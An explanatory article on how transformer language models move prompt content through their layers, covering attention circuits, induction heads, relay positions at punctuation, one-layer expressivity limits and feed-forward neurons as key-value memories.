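# How transformers carry and transform the content of a prompt across their layers

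## What happens to a prompt inside a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that predicts text. Vaswani and colleagues published the design in 2017, and it is now the dominant architecture for large language models. Given a prompt, the network assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again. The network computes the probabilities through dozens of layers, each of which adds something to a set of long lists of numbers. Researchers want to know what content those lists hold and how that content gets from the words of the prompt to the next word.

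*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right next word is "Apple". It used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Both are small by current standards, but larger models follow the same outline. This one short prompt is enough to show the route that every prompt takes, though what leads to "Apple" in particular is a separate question.

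### Tokens, positions and embeddings

Before the network runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. Common words usually have their own token, while rare names are split into several. Geva and colleagues show "Pietro Mennea" split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For simplicity, suppose each of the five words in the example prompt is one token. A token's position is its place in the prompt, so "Beats" is at position 1 and "by" is at position 5.

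The network then converts each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers (1,600 in this version of GPT-2). It looks up the token's row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every entry in the vocabulary, and that row is the token's embedding. The lookup doesn't depend on the neighbouring words, so "Beats" has the same embedding in a prompt about drumming as in one about a company. GPT-2 also adds a vector that depends only on the token's position. Without some such signal, attention would score "Music" the same wherever it appeared. Many later models put the position into the attention calculation instead.

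### The residual stream

From this point on, the network keeps one vector per position, five in all, and each layer changes these vectors only by adding to them. Each layer consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

$$h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h'))$$

Here *h* denotes the vectors that enter the layer, *h′* the same vectors after attention adds its output, and *h″* the vectors that leave the layer and enter the next one. GPT-J differs slightly because its feed-forward layer takes *h* as input, as attention does, instead of *h′*.

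The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way for later layers to access the results of earlier ones. Writing out all the additions shows this.

$$h^{L} = h^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}\right)$$

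In this sum, *h⁰* is the embedding, *L* is the number of layers, and *aˡ* and *mˡ* are the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward layer in layer *ℓ*. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the final vector at "by" is therefore the sum of 97 vectors, one embedding and 96 updates. A layer can cancel an earlier update only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The formula makes the network look simpler than it is, because every update depends on the updates before it.

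"Norm" stands for normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard scale before a layer reads it. The common version, layer normalisation, is

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the *d* numbers in the vector at one position, *γ* and *β* are learned vectors that stretch and shift each entry, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that early transformers normalised the output of each block and that modern ones normalise its input, an arrangement known as pre-norm. Llama 2 and other recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square.

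Only the copy that a layer reads is rescaled in this way, so the residual stream itself can grow as updates accumulate. If it does, an update of fixed size makes up a smaller share of what later layers read. Many papers leave normalisation out of their equations. This makes little difference for one fixed input, because *σ* is then a constant and the whole operation can be merged into the weights of the next step, but *σ* varies between inputs, so leaving normalisation out is an approximation when comparing them.

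### Attention

When the vector at "by" enters the first layer, it holds nothing about Beats Music. Attention can change that. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working side by side, and each head copies a weighted mixture of content from earlier positions to the current one. Write *xᵢ* for the normalised vector at position *i*. A head has three matrices of learned weights, which turn *xᵢ* into three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value:

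$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The head then compares the query at the current position *i* with the key at every position *j*:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m}\exp(s_{im})}$$

The dot product *qᵢ · kⱼ* is large when query and key point the same way. The number *d*<sub>head</sub> is the length of these vectors, often 64 or 128, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the length. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights *Aᵢⱼ* that add up to one, with *m* running over all positions in the prompt. Finally the head mixes the values by these weights, and a fourth matrix, *W*<sub>O</sub>, brings the mixture back to length *d*:

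$$o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The output of the attention layer at position *i* is the sum of *oᵢ* over all heads.

The remaining symbol, *Mᵢⱼ*, is the causal mask. It is zero when *j* is at or before *i*, and minus infinity when *j* comes after *i*. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later positions get zero weight.

Suppose that at position 5 a head's scores for "Beats", "Music", "is", "owned" and "by" are 1, 3, 0, 2 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of roughly 0.08, 0.62, 0.03, 0.23 and 0.03, so the head adds a mixture made up mostly of the value from "Music" to the vector at "by". At position 2, the same head can attend only to "Beats" and "Music".

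### The feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, with the same weights at all of them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\, g(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix *W₁* expands the normalised vector *x* to a greater length, typically four times *d*, or 6,400 numbers in GPT-2. The vectors *b₁* and *b₂* are learned constants. The function *g* acts on each number separately, and in the original design it replaces negative numbers with zero. Each result is the activation of one neuron. *W₂* then compresses the activations back to length *d*. Without *g*, the two matrices would combine into a single linear map and the extra width would serve no purpose.

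Current models use modified versions of these components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several variants, including grouped-query attention in Llama 3 and mixture-of-experts layers in DeepSeek-V3. Despite these changes, attention still carries content between positions, and the feed-forward layer still transforms the content at each position.

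### The output layer, and three limits on where content can go

After the last layer, the network normalises the vector at "by" once more, and the output layer multiplies it by the unembedding matrix *W*<sub>U</sub>. This gives one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model has the fact right, "Apple" has the highest probability. GPT-2 uses the transpose of its embedding matrix as *W*<sub>U</sub>.

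These equations leave content few ways to travel.

Only attention moves content between positions. Normalisation, the feed-forward layers and the output layer all process one vector at a time. If the vector at "by" holds any information about Beats Music, some attention head copied it there.

A position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. At every layer, the vector at "Music" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is owned by" or "was founded in". The computation at that position can depend on the question only if the question comes before the name.

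The output layer predicts the next token from the vector at the last position alone. During training, the network makes a prediction at every position, but the prediction for the word after "by" uses only the final vector at position 5. Any information from "Beats" has to reach that vector by the last attention layer. The final layer's updates at positions 1 to 4 have no effect on the answer.

Content can still take many routes within these limits. It might go from "Beats" straight to "by" in layer 20, or to "Music" in layer 3 and from there to "by" much later. If we track only which position holds the content after each of GPT-2's 48 attention layers, there are 249,900 possible routes from position 1 to position 5. There are more if we also track which head did the copying.

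### Features and superposition

"Content" needs a more exact meaning than numbers in a vector. Researchers speak of features. For Barez and colleagues a feature is a geometric structure in the space of a model's vectors that both predicts a human-understandable concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. In the simplest and most common case the structure is a direction, and the residual stream is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

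$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here *φᵢ* is the direction for feature *i* and *αᵢ* is how strongly the feature is present. To measure a feature, one takes the dot product of its direction with *h*. To strengthen it, one adds more of the direction. The directions need not line up with single entries of the vector, because no operation in the residual stream favours one entry over another. (Inside the feed-forward layer *g* does, which is why individual neurons there are more likely to mean something by themselves.)

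*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known case in which Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present in the input. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

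Barez and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence for features that no single direction captures, and they treat the linear account as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

A vector can hold more features than it has dimensions. In a 1,600-dimensional space, at most 1,600 directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but far more can be nearly so. Two random unit vectors in that space have a dot product of about 1/√1600, or 0.025. Suppose a vector contains one feature at strength 1, plus 16 others at the same strength in random directions. Measuring the first feature gives 1 with an error of about 0.1, which is tolerable. With 1,600 others, the error is about 1, as large as the signal. This arrangement, called superposition, works as long as few features are active at once.

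It is less certain how far trained language models rely on superposition. Templeton and colleagues identified millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while Elhage and colleagues say the residual streams of large models have at most tens of thousands of dimensions. That fits superposition well, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, partly because feature-extraction methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. There is firmer evidence that layers use small parts of the residual stream to pass along specific content. *Talking Heads*, a study of two trained language models, found that early layers wrote features into low-dimensional subspaces and later layers read them from there.

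### Ways of looking inside

Five methods account for much of what researchers know about this flow.

Probing means training a small classifier to predict a property from the vector at one layer and position, for instance whether "Music" is part of a company's name. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the property can be read from the vector.

The logit lens applies the output layer to a vector from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranking of possible output tokens at that stage. Its inventor, nostalgebraist, presented it as a partial view, since a vector may hold content that does not show up in this ranking.

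*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model to translate a vector's content into words. It takes the vector for "CEO" from one prompt and inserts it into a second prompt of repetitions ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?"), replacing the vector at the question mark. The model then tends to continue with whatever the inserted vector represents, although the layers after the insertion may add information that the vector did not contain.

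Activation patching replaces a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the vectors from the first prompt, runs the second with one of them swapped in, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift shows where the model carries content about the landmark rather than about English or places in general.

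Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues used on their factual prompts, blocks one position from attending to another. The experimenter sets the mask *Mᵢⱼ* to minus infinity for that pair, in every head, over a few neighbouring layers. If blocking "by" from attending to "Music" lowers the probability of "Apple", then content that matters to the prediction was passing directly from "Music" to "by" at those layers.

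Probing, the logit lens and Patchscopes show what is readable. They do not establish that the model uses it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, puts the contrast in terms of reading an internal state and intervening on it. A probe might recover the number of words in the prompt from the vector at "by" even if no later layer makes any use of that number. Barez and colleagues describe a direct test, amnesic probing. It takes the direction *w* that a probe relies on and removes it from the vector,

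$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and then checks whether the model does worse. If it does, and if the removal took out nothing else of importance, the model was using that content. If performance holds up, the matter stays open, because the same content may have reached the output by another route. Patching has a similar asymmetry. Copying a vector from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can disagree.

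### Simplified transformers

Nobody can follow a quarter of a million routes by hand, so much of what researchers say about transformers comes from versions with parts removed. Elhage and colleagues studied networks of at most two layers and dropped the feed-forward layers, which makes *h″* equal to *h′*. They call this omission a major weakness of their work. Some theoretical work makes attention linear by using the raw products *qᵢ · kⱼ* as weights instead of applying the softmax, so that the output follows from ordinary algebra. Other work keeps a single layer, so the last position, "by", attends only to bare embeddings, and the embedding of "Music" contains no information from "Beats".

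Reading attention weights alone is also a simplification, since it keeps *A* and ignores the vectors that the weights multiply. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the size of these vectors matters, so a weight of 0.62 on a value close to zero delivers almost nothing. Replacement models, which imitate a trained transformer with more readable parts, often hold attention fixed. In the Circuit Tracer method that Barez and colleagues describe, readable substitutes replace the feed-forward layers, while the attention weights and normalisation factors keep the values they had for one particular prompt. Every head is then a linear map, which makes content much easier to trace through it, but the fixed weights don't show why the head gave its weight to "Music" and not to "owned".

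## How does attention carry content between positions, and why does this take several layers?

In every attention head, one pair of matrices sets how much weight "by" gives to "Music", and another pair sets what the head copies from "Music". The query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, and so do the value and output matrices. Leaving out the mask and the division by the square root of *d*<sub>head</sub>, a head computes

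$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Elhage and colleagues call *W*<sub>QK</sub> the head's QK circuit and *W*<sub>OV</sub> its OV circuit. The QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them. The two interact only through the weights *Aᵢⱼ*. If "owned" and "by" both give "Music" a weight of 0.6, they receive the same contribution from it.

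Both products are large matrices (1,600 by 1,600 in the earlier GPT-2 example), but their rank is at most *d*<sub>head</sub> (64 in that example). A head therefore copies from a 64-dimensional part of the residual stream and writes into another, and two heads can write to the same position without interfering with each other.

In a one-layer model without feed-forward layers, attention heads read the token embeddings directly, so each head's circuits can be written as two tables over the vocabulary. Multiplying *W*<sub>QK</sub> by the embeddings on both sides gives a score for every pair of tokens. Multiplying *W*<sub>OV</sub> by the embeddings on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives the effect of each attended token on each output logit. For a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

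From these tables Elhage and colleagues extracted skip-trigrams, patterns in which a head at one token attends to an earlier token and raises the probability of a third. For example, a head at "in" might attend back to "keep" and make "mind" more likely. The split between the circuits produces predictable mistakes. A single head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the contribution from "keep" is the same whether the current token is "in" or "at". By a measure based on eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mainly copied, so that attending to a token made that same token more likely to come next.

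### A two-layer model as a sum of 169 paths

A second attention layer reads what the first one wrote. Let *C*<sub>h</sub> stand for everything that head *h* does once its attention weights are fixed, which is to mix the positions by those weights and multiply by its *W*<sub>OV</sub>. Without normalisation or feed-forward layers, the logits of a two-layer model are

$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(I + \sum_{h \in \text{layer 2}} C_h\Big)\Big(I + \sum_{g \in \text{layer 1}} C_g\Big)\,x^{0}$$

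where *x⁰* holds the embeddings of the prompt and *I*, the identity, is the residual connection that passes a vector on unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(I + \sum_{g} C_g + \sum_{h} C_h + \sum_{h}\sum_{g} C_h C_g\Big)\,x^{0}$$

Each term is a path from the input to the output. With two layers of 12 heads each, there is 1 path through no heads, 24 through a single head and 144 through one head in each layer, for a total of 169. The path through no heads goes straight from a token's embedding to the output layer, so it can only represent which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

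Each additional layer of 12 heads multiplies the number of paths by 13, so 12 such layers, as in the smallest GPT-2, have about 23 trillion paths.

The expansion is exact only for a given set of attention weights. Each *C*<sub>h</sub> contains weights that its head computed from the prompt through a softmax, and the heads in layer 2 computed theirs from vectors that the heads in layer 1 had already changed. Replacing "Music" with "Audio" can therefore also change the weights inside all the head terms. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model. The first records every attention pattern, and the second holds the patterns at their recorded values, which makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. So the 169 terms describe how content moved in one prompt, but they do not explain how the attention weights were determined. With feed-forward layers, the expansion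 would not hold even for fixed attention weights, because the function *g* applied to a sum is not the sum of *g* applied to its parts.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also lets researchers test how much the longer paths matter. Elhage and colleagues reran a trained two-layer model with its recorded patterns and controlled which earlier outputs each head received. Switching off all 144 two-head paths together barely changed the loss. They considered the single-head paths through layer 2 the most worth studying, but expected the two-head paths to matter more in larger models.

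### How heads combine

Despite that result, the first layer may still strongly affect the second. A head in layer 2 can use the first layer's output in its queries, keys or values, and only its use in the values shows up as a two-head path.

In V-composition, an earlier head's output enters a later head's values, and the later head carries that content onward. The two heads' attention patterns multiply, as do their OV circuits, so the pair behaves like one extra head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token together fetch content from two tokens back. In principle, a head that finds the subject of a clause could combine with one that finds the previous clause.

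In K-composition, an earlier head's output contributes to a later head's keys, which changes how well a source position matches a given query. In Q-composition, the output contributes to the later head's queries, which changes which source positions match the current position. Both change the later head's attention weights, so an analysis that holds those weights fixed does not capture either effect.

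The best-understood case of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. Given "A B … A", it predicts "B". In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by Apple. Beats", the second "Beats" is at position 8, counting the full stop as a token.

In layer 1, a head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2 it adds a transformed copy of "Beats" to the vector for "Music", in effect the mark "preceded by Beats":

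$$x_2 = e_{\text{Music}} + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{\text{Beats}}$$

Here *e* is a token's embedding and "prev" labels the layer-1 head. The same head writes "preceded by Music" at "is", and so on through the prompt.

In layer 2, the induction head at position 8 forms its query. Considering only the part of the query that comes from the token itself, its score for position 2 is

$$s_{8,2} = e_{\text{Beats}}^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_{\text{Music}} + e_{\text{Beats}}^{\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{\text{Beats}}$$

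The last term compares the current token with the token before position 2. Training has shaped the matrix product in the middle so that the term is large when the two tokens are the same. The corresponding term for position 3 compares "Beats" with "Music" and stays small, so the softmax puts most of the weight on position 2. The OV circuit then copies "Music" from there into the vector at position 8 and raises the logit for "Music".

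Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such text, but the heads still attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token. The matrices also fit the account, since the QK product above tended to match tokens with themselves and the OV circuit tended to copy them. When a prompt holds no earlier match, the heads attend to the first token and add almost nothing, an early example of an attention sink.

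The original analysis found only one layer-1 head involved, but a later correction traced this to a bug in the code that measured composition. The corrected figures show that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to several recent tokens. The basic mechanism still holds, although the trained version is more complicated than the worked example. Attention maps can also be misleading on their own. For example, a map of the layer-1 head shows that it attends to the previous token, but not that this makes the search possible one layer later.

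Larger language models also form many induction heads, and Elhage and colleagues report that these work the same way, by K-composition with a previous-token head. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as the fall in a model's prediction error at later positions in a text. However, they described their evidence for large models as preliminary and indirect.

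### Relay positions

V-composition lets content move in stages. A head can gather the content of a whole sentence at one position, and heads in later layers can read it from there instead of from the separate words. This position must be the last token of the sentence or a later one, because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to the whole sentence. The full stop is an obvious candidate, as is the label after each example in a prompt of labelled examples.

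*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) looked for relays at punctuation in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma. One experiment used a form of activation patching to swap the vectors of the first full sentence for those from another prompt, layer by layer. In the early layers, the swap usually changed the answer to match the new sentence. In later layers, its success rate dropped sharply in all three models, evidently because the content that decides the answer had already left the sentence. The paper proposes that this content moves to the full stop within the first four layers.

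The drop alone doesn't show where the content went, because heads could have copied it straight to the question at the end of the prompt. A second experiment, on GPT-2, set vectors to zero in layer 4. Zeroing only the full stops hurt performance badly, which supports the relay. Yet performance stayed high when the question mark was the only token left intact, as if it already held all the content needed. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* speculates that the other surviving tokens dilute the question mark's content when the full stops are gone, which would reconcile the two results. Zeroing also puts a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the damage may not come from lost content. The evidence is therefore stronger that content leaves the sentence early than that the full stop is its main destination.

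*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) studies the vector at the full stop. It trained decoders on the full-stop vectors of five-word lists and of two-clause sentences with a fixed pattern. It then ran 1,000 interventions, each replacing one word of the list, or one subject or object of the sentence. These experiments examine how a full stop's vector encodes several words at once, but they don't identify which attention heads brought the information there.

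### Why one layer is not enough

A one-layer model cannot mark "Music" as preceded by "Beats" before a head uses that information to choose where to attend. The head at the second "Beats" can attend to the first one, but copying from there produces "Beats" again. The token to copy is "Music", one position later, but the key there depends only on the embedding of "Music" and its position, not on the token before it.

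In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that can solve the task. The task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. A one-layer transformer with *H* heads, vectors of length *m* and *p* bits of precision can solve it on prompts of length *n* only if the product *Hmp* grows at least in proportion to *n*. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, a constant vector length and about log *n* bits of precision.

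In the proof, Alice has *r* secret bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They build a prompt in which Bob's tokens alternate with Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others, and the prompt ends with another question mark. The correct induction output at the end is the token after the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

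In a single layer, the output of a head at the last position is a weighted average of values, and each value depends on one token alone. Alice can therefore add up her own tokens' share without knowing Bob's. For each head she sends him her weighted average and the logarithm of her total weight, and Bob adds his own share and finishes the computation. The message takes about *Hmp* bits. Since it must let Bob recover any of the *r* bits, it can't be shorter than *r* bits, and with *n* = 2*r* + 1 this gives

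$$Hmp \;\geq\; \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

for some constant *C*. A feed-forward layer after attention doesn't help, because Bob can apply any function he likes to the result. With a second layer the argument fails. By then the vectors at Alice's positions already contain content from Bob's tokens, so she can't compute her share alone.

The theorem concerns growth with prompt length, and it is a weak constraint at ordinary lengths. One attention layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 has 25 heads that deliver 64 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, that is 25,600 bits, while by this argument a prompt of 1,001 tokens requires only about 500. Training experiments give more direct evidence for shorter prompts. Sanford and colleagues cite work by Bietti and colleagues, who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists a similar one-layer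 limit for a task besides induction, recognising Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets.

### Searching over pairs

*InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable gap for a numerical task. Each token is a short vector *x*, and the network must find the smallest value of 2(1 + *x*<sub>s</sub> · *x*<sub>t</sub>) over all pairs of tokens. For unit vectors, this is the squared length of their sum, so the task is to find the pair that comes closest to cancelling out.

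A two-layer transformer can find the smallest dot product among the 4,096 ordered pairs of 64 tokens by splitting the search between its layers. In layer 1, every position attends to the token most nearly opposite to its own, and the feed-forward layer computes the dot product of the two. In layer 2, a single position picks the smallest of the 64 results. One head per layer is enough, and the number of parameters grows no faster than 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the permitted error. A single-layer transformer has only one round of attention, so the feed-forward layer must recover the answer from a blurred average. If the number and width of heads are fixed, the parameter count must grow at least as fast as 1/*ε* raised to a power that increases linearly with the length of the prompt.

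These results hold under conditions that differ from a language model's. The embeddings and weights are bounded, there is no normalisation or causal mask, and the network reads its answer from an extra classification token. Adding a causal mask would change little for this construction, because the later token of any pair could still attend to the earlier one. The bound on the weights matters more because it stops a small feed-forward layer from magnifying tiny differences between two averages.

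A further theorem shows why a single round of attention is so restrictive. Softmax can easily pick out the highest-scoring token, because scaling up all the scores gives that token nearly all the weight, but no scaling does this for the second-highest. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and the second token's weight can never exceed one half. Yu and colleagues prove that the number of parameters needed to retrieve the second-highest token, or a particular lower one, to precision *ε* grows exponentially with prompt length. The proof assumes one head whose score never falls as the value being ranked rises, so the limit doesn't apply to a head with a different scoring rule that ranks the wanted token first.

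Results from trained two-layer models are consistent with the positive half of this claim. Yu and colleagues tried to reconstruct each head's top-scoring token from the vector after attention, and the error after training was as little as 8% of the error in an untrained network.

Bringing many tokens to one position creates another problem, because later layers have to separate them again. If one feed-forward network packs several tokens into a vector and another unpacks them, the number of parameters needed grows exponentially with the ratio of how many numbers are packed in to the vector's length. When the content fits in the vector, unpacking takes few parameters. This result is compatible with superposition, which relies on few features being active at once, because the lower bound is for accurately recovering arbitrary numbers in the worst case. Text is much closer to the case with few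 active features, so the bound probably overstates how many parameters language models need.

Yu and colleagues combined these requirements into a framework that tracks which input tokens remain recoverable at each position and layer. Its predictions are estimates, and they tested two of them on small trained models. When the target was a sum of *D* different maxima over pairs of 64 tokens, the framework predicted that each layer would need *D* heads. For every *D* from 2 to 6, models with *D* heads per layer reached a normalised error of around 0.00001. With one head fewer in either layer, the error was between about 0.001 and 0.01.

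The framework's other prediction is that no transformer of fixed size can keep finding the three tokens whose sum is shortest as the prompt grows, because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the prompt length. Two-layer models of three sizes all failed in the same way. Their normalised error passed 0.85 at 16 tokens and approached 1 beyond 32, where 1 is about the error a model would get by always guessing the average. These runs didn't test deeper models, and a failure in training can't prove that no suitable weights exist. The result for head counts is more convincing because a small change in the architecture made a large difference.

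### Longer matches and the role of normalisation

An ordinary induction head matches one token. Matching the last several tokens gives better predictions. The number of layers needed to match several tokens depends on parts of the transformer that attention-only models leave out.

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, studied sequences from random *k*th-order Markov processes, where the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the previous *k* symbols. To predict well, a model can find every earlier place where the last *k* symbols also occurred and count what followed. They call a head that finds these places a *k*th-order induction head.

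Attention-only transformers can do this in two layers if the first has *k* heads, one for each distance back. With one head per layer, they can instead double the number of symbols gathered at each layer. The first layer combines each symbol with its neighbour, the next combines that pair with the pair before it, and the window grows from 2 to 4 to 8. This requires about log₂ *k* layers.

Layer normalisation reduces this to three layers with one head each, however large *k* is. The first layer adds up the recent symbols with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, so that every history gives a different sum, as in a binary code. But comparing these sums by dot product can favour the wrong history. Suppose there are two symbols, a and b, and *k* is 3. The history "a b a" gives 1 + 4 = 5 for a and 2 for b, or (5, 2), while "a a a" gives (7, 0). The dot product of (5, 2) with itself is 29, but with (7, 0)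 it is 35, so a head meant to match "a b a" would give more weight to "a a a".

Normalisation fixes this by scaling every sum to length one. The dot product of (5, 2) with itself is then 1, and with (7, 0) it is about 0.93. The correct history now scores highest, and scaling up the scores lets softmax put almost all the weight on it. The construction uses another layer to shift the code by one position, for the same reason that an ordinary induction head needs a previous-token head. It also needs roughly *k* bits of numerical precision on top of the logarithm of the prompt length, so it can't handle very long histories at the precision that models normally use.

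Rajaraman and colleagues also proved lower bounds for attention-only models, assuming that attention in every layer before the last depends only on positions, not on symbols. Under that assumption, with one head per layer, two layers can't form an induction head of order 4 or higher, and three layers can't form one of order 6 or higher. Full transformers with one head per layer did better in training. Two-layer models learned order 4, and three-layer models learned order 8, the highest order tested. Earlier experiments by Edelman and colleagues had suggested that single-head models couldn't learn beyond order 1, and Rajaraman and colleagues attribute the difference partly to longer training.

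The comparison supports the view that normalisation and feed-forward layers reduce the number of layers needed, with some reservations. The assumption held well in a trained model at order 1, where the first layer attended to the previous symbol almost regardless of the input, but less well at higher orders, where attention depended more on the symbols. Low loss also doesn't prove that the trained networks use the binary code. Still, an attention-only analysis can clearly overestimate the depth a real transformer needs.

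Rajaraman and colleagues show that, even with these extra components, a one-layer transformer can match three symbols accurately only if its number of heads or its vector length grows almost in proportion to the prompt's length.

### The order of the layers

In all these constructions, the steps have to happen in the right order. A head reads the residual stream as it is at the start of its layer, so it can't use anything computed in later layers. It also can't use the output of another head in its own layer, because those heads run in parallel. If training had put the previous-token head in layer 2 and the matching head in layer 1, the mark "preceded by Beats" would be written only after the matching head had searched for it.

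A 48-layer model can therefore perform at most 48 attention steps in a row, and often fewer useful ones, since each step needs a suitable head in the right layer. Suppose the vector at "Music" first contains the owner's name after layer 30. A head in layer 20 that is good at copying company names to the end of the prompt runs too early to copy this one, so the model needs another such head in layer 31 or later. The model can get around this by generating text. Once it has written "Apple", the word enters the next run as a token, and every layer can read it.

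## What do the feed-forward layers do to the content that attention delivers?

The word "Apple" doesn't occur in the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", so the model has to produce it from its weights rather than have an attention head copy it to the end. A head can do part of this, because *W*<sub>OV</sub> transforms whatever the head copies, but it applies the same linear map to every vector. A feed-forward layer can respond to a combination of features and write something that none of them would have triggered alone. Feed-forward layers also hold most of the weights. A standard layer has about 8*d*² weights in its feed-forward part and 4*d*² in attention, or roughly 20 million and 10 million per layer in the 48-layer GPT-2.

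### Neurons as key-value memories

The feed-forward formula is easier to interpret when written neuron by neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x + c_i)\, v_i + b_2$$

Here *kᵢ* is the *i*th row of *W₁*, *cᵢ* is the *i*th entry of *b₁*, and *vᵢ* is the *i*th column of *W₂*. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with its key, *kᵢ*. If the match is strong enough, the neuron fires and adds its value, *vᵢ*, to the output in proportion to its activation. The key and value are fixed after training, so only the activation depends on the prompt.

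In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called these pairs memories because the formula nearly matches that of an earlier type of network that looks up stored values by their keys. The formula also resembles attention, but the keys and values come from the weights instead of from other positions. The layer has no softmax to make the neurons compete, so hundreds can fire at once.

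"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested whether individual feed-forward neurons respond to recognizable patterns in text, using a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most strongly. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the sentence beginnings. A neuron in layer 1 responded to those ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 13 responded to those that broke off in the middle of a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

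Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's value by the output matrix to see what the neuron writes, much as the logit lens does with a vector from the residual stream. One neuron in layer 15 most strongly promoted the token "part", and 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". Such matches were rare. Even in the upper layers, a value's top token matched the continuation of the text that most activated its neuron in at most about 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the first ten layers the rate was close to zero, possibly because those layers write in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

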